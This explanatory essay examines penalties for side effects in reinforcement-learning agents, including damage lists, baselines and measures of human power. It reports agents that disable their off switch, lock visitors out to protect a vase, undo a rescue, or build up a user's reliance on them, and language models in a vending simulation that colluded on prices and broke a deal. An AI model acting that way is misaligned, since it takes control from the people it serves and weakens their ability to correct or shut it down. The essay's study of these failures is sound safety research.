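A penalty of 100 also makes the robot overly cautious. Each percentage point of risk lowers its expected reward by 1 point, the value of two cups. If every route to the kitchen carries a 3% chance of breaking the vase, even five cups, worth 2.5 points, are worth less than the expected loss of 3, so the robot does best by standing still. Krakovna and colleagues face the same problem with their added term, and give it the largest weight that still lets the agent complete its task.

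Another approach doesn't require the designer to decide how many cups a vase is worth. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), a review of the field, describes a method in which the designer sets a slack, the amount of task performance the agent may give up, and the agent avoids side effects as far as the slack allows. With a slack of 0.2 points, the robot would leave the battery behind whether a broken vase counted for 10 or 100. The review also describes a method in which the agent stops working if it cannot avoid side effects.

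The penalty should also grow with the damage. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) criticises measures that penalise an agent equally for breaking one vase or a hundred. If the list contains only the entry "a vase is broken", a robot that has already broken one faces no further penalty and has no reason to keep avoiding the hallway. Penalising each broken vase fixes this, but it also assigns different penalties to end states that previously had the same one. In a flat with a hundred vases, the term now has 101 possible values.

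### What the list leaves out

A robot can also avoid every penalty by doing damage that isn't on the list. Suppose a third route to the kitchen crosses the balcony and a tray of tomato seedlings. It is as quick as the hallway, so it earns 2.5 points, more than either of the other routes once breaking the vase loses the robot a point. The robot tramples the seedlings, and a larger penalty for the vase would make no difference. Before the designer added the penalty, the balcony scored no better than the hallway, so the penalty that protects the vase also gives the robot its reason to go over the seedlings.

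Krakovna and colleagues connect this difficulty to the frame problem in classical AI, the problem of specifying everything that an action does not change. A designer who wants no side effects likewise has to think of everything the agent should leave alone. In practice, they write, designers modify the reward by hand, a piece at a time, and miss whatever they failed to foresee. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which presents an environment for testing whether agents avoid side effects, notes that it would be trivial to train an agent to pass by penalising the side effects that the test measures. Its designers keep those effects out of the agent's reward because real side effects tend to be too numerous to list.

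Gaps in the list of penalised damage matter more as agents get better at searching. Suppose a list covers 95% of the harmful shortcuts in an environment, and whether it covers one shortcut is independent of whether it covers another. If an agent can find only one harmful shortcut, there is a 5% chance that the shortcut is unlisted and so carries no penalty. An agent that can find ten has about a 40% chance of finding at least one unlisted shortcut, and an agent that can find a hundred has a chance of over 99%.

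*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a more general model, in which a person cares about several attributes of the world but the agent's reward mentions only some of them. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any such reward indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. A robot with twenty steps cannot optimise indefinitely, which limits how bad the outcome can get, but twenty steps are enough for it to do more damage to the seedlings than a designer would accept.

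Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that letting the person update the reward over time can lead to better outcomes. With a damage list, the person would add the seedlings after the first accident. This is a sensible way to run a household robot, but it works only for damage that people can notice, can tolerate once, and can respond to by changing the agent. If people lose control of the agent, they can no longer correct the list.

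### Putting loss of control on the list

The obvious response is to add loss of human control to the list of penalised harms, because people who keep control can repair other gaps in the list as they appear. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a safety engineering method to AI, reports a similar view, that loss of control is a harm in itself, alongside financial loss and loss of life.

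*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) defines such a penalty for the off switch. The agent has five separate scores, for deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing the task. The switch counts as working in a given state if the agent would shut down after waiting for the human and being told "off". The agent estimates the probability that the switch works before and after its action, and loses points in proportion to the change. It therefore has to predict what would happen if someone used the switch, even when nobody does.

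Nayebi gives the safety scores enough weight that the task score cannot outweigh them, which is possible only because the task's value has a limit. The household robot can earn at most 2.5 points from cups. For a one-percentage-point loss of switch access to outweigh all of those points, the penalty for a dead switch must exceed 250, and for a loss of one hundredth of a percentage point, it must exceed 25,000. No finite penalty outweighs the cups at every level of risk, so somebody has to decide on the smallest loss that counts. With suitable weights, Nayebi proves that in a single round the best policy waits for the human, leaves the switch as usable as it was, and says only true things. A further theorem bounds the probability of a violation over many rounds with imperfectly learned scores.

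Nayebi also proves that responding to human control and benefiting people are logically independent, so an agent can obey every shutdown command and still do more harm than good. If an attacker can modify the agent, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary modified version will ever violate the conditions. But Nayebi shows that checking is feasible over a limited number of steps, which favours short episodes.

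Lists of conditions for control can have gaps too. Researchers commonly ask five things of an agent with a shutdown button:

- It shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It does not prevent people from pressing it.
- It does not try to get it pressed.
- Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal task.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) constructs an agent that provably satisfies all five conditions and a sixth. It then describes a case where the agent is less open to correction than its designer would like.

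### What that entry would have to measure

A working off switch is of little use if its owner doesn't know that anything is wrong. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose oversight, from passive loss, in which people delegate important decisions out of trust or competitive pressure until the decisions are too complex or opaque for them to supervise. Passive loss can happen even if no system seeks power and every off switch still works.

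*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires people to have the ability to revise their goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The parts of the systems they rely on must also not work against each other. Disruption can damage any of these without giving control to anyone else. A robot that accidentally unplugs the router may leave its owner unable to see or direct what happens in the flat, although the robot gains nothing. The paper adds that control always belongs to somebody, at some level. An entry on the list of penalised damage that protects the owner's control over the flat may therefore do nothing for a lodger.

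A terminal penalty needs a number, and researchers disagree about how to get one. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count the goals that a person can effectively reach:

$$W=\log_2\sum_g V(g)^{\zeta}$$

Here $V(g)$ is the probability that the person would achieve goal $g$ if they wanted it, and $\zeta$ is a number above 1 that gives extra weight to reliable results. An owner who can achieve any one of sixteen goals with certainty has 4 bits of power. If the robot locks a door and leaves only four of them achievable, the owner's power falls to 2 bits. With $\zeta = 2$, a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit of power, while a choice between two coin tosses with four different outcomes between them gives 0 bits.

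To measure people's power, the agent needs a good model of how the world responds to people's actions, along with assumptions about their habits, how rationally they choose, and what they expect of each other. It does not have to know what they actually want. Heitzig and Potham propose that an agent should increase this quantity, whereas a damage list would use it only to identify end states in which people have too little power.

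Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, objects to averaging over possible goals, because the result then depends on how likely one takes each goal to be. He sets four conditions for a measure of power:

- It does not depend on a probability distribution over goals.
- It tracks the ability to make outcomes different, and not the good luck of having valuable outcomes nearby.
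- It assigns the AI no power when its messages have no effect, and the power of an agent acting directly when people always obey.
- It allows a subtraction, so that the loss is a single number.

Oberman defines a person's power as what they can guarantee themselves whatever the AI says. He measures the loss of power against what the same person could have achieved without the AI. This avoids weighing goals against each other, but the final number depends on what the person wanted at the start, so somebody has to know that. Oberman notes that the baseline stays fixed while people's unaided skills fade with disuse, and he leaves out changes in what they want.

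In Oberman's model, an AI can only give advice, but each message can increase the share of decisions in which the person follows it. For example, if each exchange converts a tenth of the remaining independent decisions while 2% of the existing reliance fades, a person who starts out fully independent follows the advice 77% of the time after twenty exchanges. An AI rewarded for approval may have a reason to build up this reliance, depending on the length of the session. In one of his examples, the best policy does so in sessions of sixteen rounds but never in sessions of fifteen. Keeping sessions short can therefore remove this incentive, but a designer would have to know how short they need to be.

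The designer must also decide how the penalty depends on the measurement. If it grows with every small loss of the owner's power, few end states tie, and the robot has a reason to consider anything that affects the owner's power. With a threshold, many end states still tie. Suppose the robot loses points only if an episode leaves the owner with less than 80% of the power they had at its start. A robot that removes 1% of the owner's remaining power in each episode is never penalised, yet after a hundred episodes the owner has only 37% of their original power. Measuring from the day the robot arrived would trigger the penalty in the twenty-third episode, but it would also penalise the robot for any power the owner had lost to something else.

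## When chance or other people can cause the damage

A terminal penalty depends on how the episode ends, regardless of who or what caused that outcome. A robot alone in a flat can avoid a penalty for a broken vase by staying clear of the vase. If a visitor, a cat or a draught could also break it, the robot can be penalized without touching it, so keeping them away from the vase raises the robot's expected score.

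### The locked door

Suppose, again for illustration, that the robot loses 100 points if the vase is broken, and that there is a 10% chance that someone coming through the flat breaks it before the episode ends. The robot can cut this risk to 1% by locking everyone out, but it loses 1 point because it could have delivered two cups in the time this takes.

1. With the door open, the expected penalty is 0.10 × 100 = 10.
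2. With the door locked, it is 0.01 × 100 = 1.
3. Locking the door therefore saves 9 points. After the cost of 1, the robot is 8 points better off, so it locks the door.

The damage list doesn't mention doors or people. The robot locks the door only because people are the main threat to the vase.

Chance also removes the limit on how many options are worth having under a short damage list. Once the risk is down to 1%, cutting it to 0.1% is worth another 0.9 points, so the robot may have a reason to secure the windows too. A larger penalty strengthens this incentive, although it deterred the robot from fetching the spare battery. With a penalty of 1,000, the lock is worth 90 points.

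The lock gives the robot power over the visitors, and its score doesn't count their loss of control. Bystanders can lose control even without a damage penalty. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied assistants that help one user in a grid world shared with another person. The assistant reduced the other person's control in 27% to 96% of the generated environments, depending strongly on its objective and abilities. The study didn't examine damage penalties, so it doesn't show how often one would lead to a locked door.

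### Interference, formally

To test for an interference incentive, Krakovna and colleagues set the task reward to zero everywhere. Let $W_\pi(s_0)$ be the expected discounted total of the added term when the agent starts in state $s_0$ and follows policy $\pi$, and let $\pi'$ be the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. There is an interference incentive if some policy $\pi_{\text{int}}$ does better than the baseline policy:

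$$W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0).$$

For a terminal penalty without discounting, $W$ is minus the expected penalty. Doing nothing gives −10 and locking the door gives −1, so the interference incentive is 9 points. The cups that the robot fails to deliver don't count, because they belong to the task. If locking the door meant losing 20 points' worth of cups, the robot would leave it open, but the incentive would still be 9 points.

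### Penalising only damage beyond the baseline

If nothing happens by chance, comparing the outcome with what would have happened had the robot stayed idle, and giving no credit for doing better, removes this incentive. The robot loses points only for a broken vase that would otherwise have been intact at the end of the episode, so doing nothing scores 0 and no policy can score higher. Krakovna and colleagues prove a similar result for the reward they add for keeping future tasks possible, but only for deterministic environments.

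When chance is involved, "what would have happened" is ambiguous. In a simulation of the evening, a list of random numbers might decide whether a visitor stumbles. To find the baseline outcome, the designer can rerun the simulation with an idle robot, using either the same list or a new one.

| Damage that costs points | Expected penalty, door open | Expected penalty, door locked | Saved by locking |
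|---|---|---|---|
| Any broken vase | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Only damage beyond the baseline, new random numbers | 9 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Only damage beyond the baseline, same random numbers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the same random numbers, a visitor who breaks the real vase also breaks the one in the rerun. The robot loses nothing by leaving the door open, and locking it would waste a point. (The table assumes that the breakages that locking fails to prevent would have happened anyway.)

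If the simulation uses new random numbers, the robot loses points whenever the real visitor is clumsy and the simulated one is not. This happens 9% of the time (0.10 × 0.90) with the door open and 0.9% of the time with it locked. The baseline removes only a tenth of the incentive. In general, the share removed equals the chance of the accident in the baseline, so the baseline helps least against rare accidents.

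Using the average baseline outcome gives the same figures. The average baseline loss is 10 points, so a broken vase counts as 90 points worse than the baseline, and locking saves 9 − 0.9 = 8.1 points.

Krakovna and colleagues discuss nearly the same case in an appendix. A person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere when the person would break the vase, and should not break it itself in the other 90% of cases. They therefore suggest comparing outcomes under the same random seed, the number from which a simulation generates all its chance events. They write that it is unclear how anyone could do this outside a simulation.

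A designer could remove the robot's reason to lock the door by comparing only the averages and applying the cap afterwards, but this would let a reduction in one risk offset an increase in another. An open door gives an average loss of 10 against a baseline of 10, and a locked door gives 1. Neither is worse than the baseline, so the robot gains nothing by locking the door. But if it did lock the door, it could then add nine percentage points of risk through its own carelessness without penalty.

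An example from Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, shows why that matters. A disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, which is better than no treatment, but the second kills one patient in ten who would otherwise have lived. Comparing averages can't tell the two treatments apart. Richens and colleagues instead define harm by comparing each outcome with what the same patient would have experienced under a default action:

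$$\text{harm}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\;U(\text{default outcome})-U(\text{actual outcome})\}\big].$$

Here $U$ is the person's welfare, and both outcomes share the same chance events. The harm is 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second. This is the capped penalty with the same random numbers, applied to welfare.

They also describe an investment example similar to the locked door. Alice has invested $80 and can expect a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it and give back the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that maximises the average return minus a penalty for variance never makes the trade, although the trade could only help her. If the penalty is high enough, it cancels the investment. Its objective does not distinguish losses it causes from losses the market causes, so it takes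 control of the investment to suppress both. An assistant with a penalty for harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never lowers Alice's expected return.

Choosing better numbers for the damage list can't fix this in general. Richens and colleagues prove that for any objective that depends only on the action, its context and the outcome, the environment can change so that a best policy does needless harm. A plain terminal penalty is one such objective. Harm is needless if some other action would have harmed the person less and been at least as good for them on average. Retraining in the new environment doesn't help. The proof covers single decisions by an agent that affects one person, and it assumes that the person cares about outcomes and not only about which action the agent takes.

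### When the robot's own task adds to the risk

Even with the same random numbers, the robot can have a reason to lock the door. Suppose it stacks cups in the hallway while it works, and visitors stepping around the stack raise the risk of a broken vase from 10% to 15%. At least 5% of evenings now end with a broken vase that would have survived if the robot had done nothing, so the expected penalty is at least 5. Locking everyone out still cuts the total risk to 1%, so the expected penalty can't exceed 1. Locking the door therefore reduces the expected penalty by at least 4 points, which leaves a net gain of at least 3 after subtracting the 1 point the robot loses by locking it.

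This is not an interference incentive by the formal definition, because a robot with no task would leave the cups alone and score 0, the best possible score. The definition therefore does not cover a reason for control that appears only when the robot has a task, which it nearly always does. The robot no longer has a reason to prevent accidents that would have happened anyway, but it has a reason to stop people from reacting badly to what it has done.

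The designer could try not to penalise damage that comes through other people's reactions. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) gives a way to split an action's effect into a part that runs through other agents' behaviour and a part that runs through the environment. If only the second part were penalised, the robot would have no reason to use the lock in this example, but it would also have no reason to take care over where it stacks the cups.

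People's own judgements may favour leaving such damage out. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants read about a human and an AI system that both contributed to a hack. When the AI had medium agency, participants assigned more causality and blame to whichever of the two carried out the hacking. If the same pattern holds for the vase, most people would blame the visitor, whereas a baseline comparison counts the whole loss against the robot.

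### Finding out what would have happened

A real evening can't be rerun with the same stumbles, and observing many evenings doesn't fully make up for that. Suppose the owner finds that the vase breaks on 10% of evenings when the robot is idle and 15% when it works. The share of evenings on which the vase breaks only because the robot is working could be as low as 5%, if every visitor who would have broken the vase anyway still does, or as high as 15%, if the robot's presence changes which visitors have accidents. The expected penalty could therefore be between 5 and 15. Richens and colleagues need a causal model of the environment to settle such questions, although they also describe how to calculate an upper bound on harm without one.

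Several papers from 2026 try to work out which of an agent's actions caused an outcome, mostly for software agents built on language models. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) uses runs with randomised interventions to estimate the effect of stepping in at particular decisions. It doesn't need to replay runs, so it is practical outside simulations. But randomised runs reveal average effects, and the recorded evenings show how much uncertainty an average can leave about the cause of a particular outcome.

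Software does allow some replay. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that use tools over many steps, builds alternative branches that share the agent's history and a snapshot of its environment up to a chosen decision. The branches differ only in the intervention at or after that point, so comparing them is fairer than comparing two separate runs. The penalty in the third row of the table would also require the chance events after the branch to match.

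*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) analyses an artificial chain of four steps. The second step retrieves a value, either 0 or 1, and the fourth acts on it but does the opposite one time in ten. The outcome is the average of these two steps' values, and the first and third steps have no influence. Changing one step and rerunning everything after it with new chance events makes the first step appear to have exactly the same effect as the second, because redoing either one also redoes the retrieval. Rerunning with the original chance events correctly gives the first and third steps an effect of zero.

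But the decisive step also scores zero on about one run in ten. On those runs, the fourth step does the opposite of what the second step found, so changing the second step pushes the two halves of the outcome in opposite directions and the effects cancel. An agent with a penalty based on shared chance events would not be penalized for such a step. Mahale concludes that a zero does not prove a step had no effect. The effects cancel only when they are equal and opposite, which may be rare in practice. Mahale planned a test on a live system but did not have access to a suitable one.

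The agent also has to estimate the baseline when it chooses what to do, and its estimate may differ from the designer's. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that an AI system's observed behaviour puts bounds on how harmful the system could believe a decision to be, compared with a default. An outside observer can therefore only partly determine the agent's view.

### Sushi and a conveyor belt

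The comparison so far has been with a robot that does nothing from the start of the episode. Other baselines are possible, and *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* tests three of them on agents in small grids:

- The starting state is the environment as the agent first found it.
- The inaction baseline is the state that the environment would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
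- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that it would be in if the agent had done everything as before except its last action.

Unlike a terminal penalty, the penalty in these experiments applies at every step. The agent's score for a step is $r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$, where $r$ is the task reward, $s'$ the baseline state, $d$ a measure of how far the actual state falls short of it, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The paper's preferred measure is *relative reachability*:

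$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s}\max\{R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\}.$$

$R(x;y)$ measures how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can't get there, and in the discounted version it falls with every step needed. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all the states in the environment. For example, two vases that can each be whole or broken give four states. Breaking one vase makes two of them permanently unreachable, for a penalty of 1/2, and breaking both makes three unreachable, for a penalty of 3/4.

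In the sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way. It should leave the dish alone. In the vase environment, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. It should then leave the vase where it is. A scaled score of 1 stands for the desired behaviour and 0 for the undesired behaviour. With the discounted version of relative reachability, the agents did as follows:

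| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Starting state | 0: takes the dish off the belt | Does well |
| Inaction | Close to 1 | 0: rescues the vase, then puts it back |
| Stepwise inaction | Close to 1 | Does well |

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent loses points when the person eats, because nobody can restore the dish afterwards. The agent therefore stops the person from eating, for the same reason that the robot locks the door. The inaction baseline removes this reason, because the person would have eaten even if the agent had done nothing.

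In the vase environment, the inaction baseline causes a different problem, called *offsetting* in the paper. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so rescuing it departs from the baseline, and the agent keeps losing points for as long as the vase stays intact. The agent scores highest by collecting its 50 points and then returning the vase to the belt. The undiscounted version of relative reachability avoids this problem because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and makes no state unreachable.

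The failures in the table are stronger evidence than the successes. The experimenters tried eight values of $\beta$ for each penalty and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true objective, which a designer outside a laboratory could not measure. A score of 0 therefore means that all eight settings failed, while a success shows only that at least one setting worked, in a tiny environment, for an agent with a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing.

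In another experiment, the agent could disable an off switch to reach its goal before being shut down. With the inaction baseline, agents that lost points only for decreases in reachability disabled the switch, while those that lost points for any change left it alone. This is probably because an agent that stays on can reach more states than one that is shut down, and the cap at zero means that gains in reachability are not penalized. So the cap that stops the robot from guarding the vase against visitors can also let it gain control over its own shutdown without penalty. The result did not appear in a different test environment, where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

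### Why a terminal penalty cannot use the stepwise baseline

The stepwise baseline did best in these tests, and researchers still use it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), for example, combines it with a penalty for negative effects only. But it is of little use for a penalty that applies once, at the end of the episode, because the robot would then be compared with one that had acted the same way until the twentieth step and done nothing on that step. A vase that the robot broke on the fifth step would be broken in the baseline too.

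Stepwise comparison has a weakness even when it applies throughout. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open a door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent can forecast this, and it loses points for the vase when it opens the door. From then on, the open door is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by closing it. With the inaction baseline, the agent has a reason to close the door, because the vase would be intact if the agent had never gone out.

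Closing the door is also a form of offsetting, but a welcome one, because the owner did not want the door open for its own sake, whereas they did want the vase off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the task reward to make this distinction. If the agent earns reward for every moment the vase is safe, and not just for lifting it off the belt, it has no reason to put it back.

A terminal penalty with a damage list and a cap avoids the unwanted kind of offsetting more simply, because it never deducts points for a vase that is whole but would otherwise have been broken. It still needs a forecast of what happens after the end state, or the robot could end its episode with a vase in mid-air without being penalized for the break.

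### Damage the robot allows

A robot with this penalty has no reason to save the vase from the owner's cat, even if it only has to reach out an arm. Krakovna and colleagues accept that doing nothing can have bad outcomes, but reply that the agent doesn't cause them and that the baseline is meant to filter out such outcomes, not to model good conduct. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise observes that research on side effects uses the baseline to measure an agent's impact, not its performance.

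That reply works for the cat, but not when doing nothing is dangerous. An agent driving a car on a winding road will crash if it does nothing. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car makes nothing worse, so the agent loses no points for it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, which gives this example, suggests "following the road" as a better default but notes that such defaults are hard to define for tasks in general.

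Richens and colleagues choose the default according to what the agent owes people. Alice doesn't harm Bob by not giving him a set of golf clubs, unless she works in a golf shop and he has already paid for them, because then the default is that she hands them over. Whoever sets the default therefore decides what counts as damage, and could choose one that makes the agent look harmless. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a way of pricing the risks of agents' actions, deals with this by writing the default action into the contract, so that the operator can't change it after seeing the price.

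*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default level of welfare instead of a default action. In the simplest case, as Richens and colleagues summarise it, an action is harmful if the person ends up below that level and would have done better had the agent acted differently. If the default is an intact vase, a robot that lets the cat break it now counts as having done harm, but this again gives the robot a reason to keep visitors out.

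Baselines can also fail to penalise damage that the agent does itself. If the cat is going to break the vase at step 12, the robot can break it at step 11 without losing a point. Philosophers call this the pre-emption problem. In the version that Richens and colleagues discuss, Alice robs Bob moments before Eve would have robbed him. They solve it by holding Eve's actual behaviour fixed. She did not rob Bob, so without Alice he would still have his property. For the robot, this means comparing the broken vase with an outcome in which neither the robot nor the cat breaks it.

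The designer then has to decide whose behaviour to hold fixed, and may not be able to do so from the causal facts alone. Richens and colleagues describe two cases. In one, a thief takes one dollar, which prevents a worse thief from taking two. In the other, a bystander shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The cases have the same causal structure, but many people would say that only the thief did harm.

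An agent can avoid causing harm without losing much performance. Richens and colleagues tested their measure of harm on a model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to clinical trial data. Compared with the dose that gives the greatest average benefit, a lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and average benefit by only 2%.

The larger drawback of the baseline penalty is that the agent no longer protects the vase. Suppose the robot could put the vase on a high shelf, losing 0.1 points but cutting the risk to 1%, as the lock does. Under the plain penalty it would gain 8.9 points, more than it gains from locking the door, so it would use the shelf and leave the visitors alone. Under the baseline penalty it would neither move the vase nor lock the door. The owner can get the robot to move the vase by giving it a few points for doing so before guests arrive. Giving it points for the vase's survival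 would bring back the full 9-point incentive to control the visitors whenever no shelf is available.

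## When the agent is scored on what it holds at the end

A terminal term can also score the agent's own possessions. Batteries, keys and money are useful for many goals, so an agent that earns points for finishing with them has a direct incentive to accumulate resources. This conclusion doesn't require counting end states. Penalising the agent for finishing with them reverses the incentive, which makes possessions the most favourable case for a terminal penalty.

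### Keys and swords

Turner and Tadepalli analyse such a score in Montezuma's Revenge. The final screen shows which keys, swords, torches and amulets the player is carrying, and the score adds a fixed weight for each item, such as 2 for a key and 5 for a sword. The first room contains only a key, but a player that explores three more rooms can also find a sword.

A player that stays in the first room can finish with nothing, for a score of 0, or with a key, for 2. One that explores can finish with a sword, for 5, or with both items, for 7. A perfect maximiser leaves the room and collects both. It would do so for any positive weights, even 50 for the key and 1 for the sword, because the sword adds to the key's points.

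Turner and Tadepalli make a weaker claim because they consider learning algorithms that may not find the best policy. Such an algorithm might settle for the key when the key has the higher weight, but it would then choose the sword if the two weights were swapped.

Developers already test language models with scores of this kind. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year and is scored only on its final money balance, averaged over five runs. Unsold stock counts for nothing, so a model should run its stock down before the year ends to get the highest score. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a version in which three models ran competing machines and could email each other. They began coordinating prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a price floor and then undercut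 it. The most successful model, Claude Opus 5, ended the year with an average of $11,182. The report describes no comparison with other ways of scoring, so it's unclear how much of this behaviour came from the score.

### Reversing the signs

A designer who wants a score without positive numbers could subtract 7 from every total or reverse the sign of each weight. These changes have opposite effects:

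| Held at the end | Key 2, sword 5 | Same total, minus 7 | Key −2, sword −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −7 | 0 |
| Key | 2 | −5 | −2 |
| Sword | 5 | −2 | −5 |
| Both | 7 | 0 | −7 |

Subtracting 7 from every total doesn't change their order, so finishing with both items is still best. Reversing the signs changes the totals from 0, 2, 5 and 7 to 0, −2, −5 and −7, so the more a player holds, the more it loses. Finishing empty-handed is then best, and the player gains nothing by leaving the first room.

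Multiplying by a positive number is as harmless as subtracting a constant. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that scaling a whole reward function by a positive constant never changes which policies are optimal. Multiplying by −1 turns the ranking upside down. (If the agent also has a task reward, scaling the terminal term alone does matter, because it changes how many cups a key is worth.)

Changing the weights is also different from changing the totals. Suppose the designer takes 3 points off each weight, so a key scores −1 and a sword 2. This subtracts nothing from an empty inventory, 3 from a single item and 6 from a pair, and the best result is now a sword alone. According to Turner and Tadepalli, the player needs a key to leave the first room. It therefore picks one up despite the negative weight and makes sure the key is gone by the end.

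The household robot can exploit the same loophole. The spare battery was worth 0.2 points in extra deliveries. If the robot loses 0.3 points for finishing with a spare battery in its tray, but can put the battery down on the last step without losing points, fetching it is still worth 0.2 points. The penalty discourages fetching only if the robot can't get rid of the battery in time. It removes the reason to keep resources at the end of an episode, but the robot can still benefit from using them earlier to do its task.

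Even so, this is the clearest case for a terminal penalty. An agent that starts with nothing already has the best possible terminal score. It doesn't have to guard anything or stop anyone from acting, because if a visitor drops a battery into its tray, it can take the battery out again. But an agent that starts with something has a reason to get rid of it. A robot that begins the evening with the owner's house key scores no better for returning it than for dropping it down a drain.

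The theorems can obscure how much the sign of the weights matters. Turner and Tadepalli's fuller analysis covers all four kinds of item and allows any weights, including negative ones. They conclude that at least three times as many reassignments of the weights favour leaving the first room as favour staying. If the four weights are all negative and all different, finishing empty-handed is best under all 24 reassignments. In their model, the agent then picks at random among the final screens that show an empty inventory. Most of those screens lie outside the first room, so the agent usually leaves. With negative weights, this tendency to leave comes entirely from the tie-breaking rule. If the agent instead stayed whenever leaving gained nothing, all 24 reassignments would favour staying.

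When some weights are positive and others negative, whether the player can score higher by leaving the room depends on the items available only outside. Suppose the player can carry one item of each kind, in any combination. Leaving then allows a higher score if the sword, the torch or the amulet has a positive weight. If each weight were equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of this would be seven in eight, and each further kind of item outside would halve the chance that leaving doesn't help. A designer can choose the signs deliberately, but one mistaken sign among many is enough to give the agent a reason to leave.

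### Penalising broken items instead

Changing the reward to a penalty removes the incentive to collect resources because the scored items are themselves resources. If the penalty instead applies to something that resources help to protect or repair, the agent again has an incentive to collect them.

Suppose the robot loses 10 points for a broken vase, but a mended vase counts as whole. The hallway route breaks the vase three times in ten. A pot of glue would let the robot mend it nine times in ten, but fetching the glue reduces the task reward by 0.1 points.

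| Plan | Task reward | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long way round | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Hallway without glue | 2.5 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Hallway with glue | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.1 |

A robot without a terminal penalty would go through the hallway and ignore the glue. The penalty makes the glue worth fetching, and the robot then uses the risky route after all. The inaction baseline doesn't remove this incentive, because the robot itself breaks the vase.

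The designer could add a penalty for tools the robot is holding at the end. The robot would mend the vase and then put the glue down. This penalty also wouldn't apply to a lock on the door or padding around the vase, because the robot isn't holding them.

The incentive to gather protective tools is still limited, because for a given plan they can never save more than the expected penalty. The first pot of glue cuts that penalty from 3 points to 0.3. A second pot that gave the robot another try with the same chance of success would save only 0.27 more. By contrast, under a score that adds 5 points per sword, the hundredth sword is worth as much as the first.

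### A small reward for a useful state

Designers may reward an agent for having something useful when all they really want is what the agent could achieve with it. The stepping-stone example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, shows how costly that can be. The agent's score is its average reward per step over an endless future, and its environment has three states:

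- **The common state** earns nothing. An agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- **The stepping stone** costs 1 point per step. The agent can stay there or move to the goal.
- **The goal** earns a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state.

The best policy is to keep moving. A round trip takes 1/ε + 2 steps on average and earns M − 1 points, so the average reward per step is

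$$r_*=\frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon}.$$

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, numbers chosen here for illustration, a round trip takes 102 steps and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step.

Now suppose the designer scores the stepping stone at M/20 instead of −1, because reaching it is a sign of progress. With these numbers, it earns 5 points per step:

| Policy | Average by the designer's score | True average |
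|---|---|---|
| Keep moving | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay on the stepping stone | 5 | −1 |

The agent stays on the stepping stone forever. Its true average of −1 is the lowest any policy can get in this environment. The goal still has twenty times the score of the stepping stone, but an agent that goes there then earns nothing for about 100 steps.

The reward for the stepping stone can't be arbitrarily small. An appendix to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives the exact condition. If the other two rewards are correct, the stepping stone's reward must exceed εM/(1 + ε). In this example, that threshold is about 0.99, or just under 1% of the goal's reward. A reward of M/20 is large enough only if ε is below 1/19.

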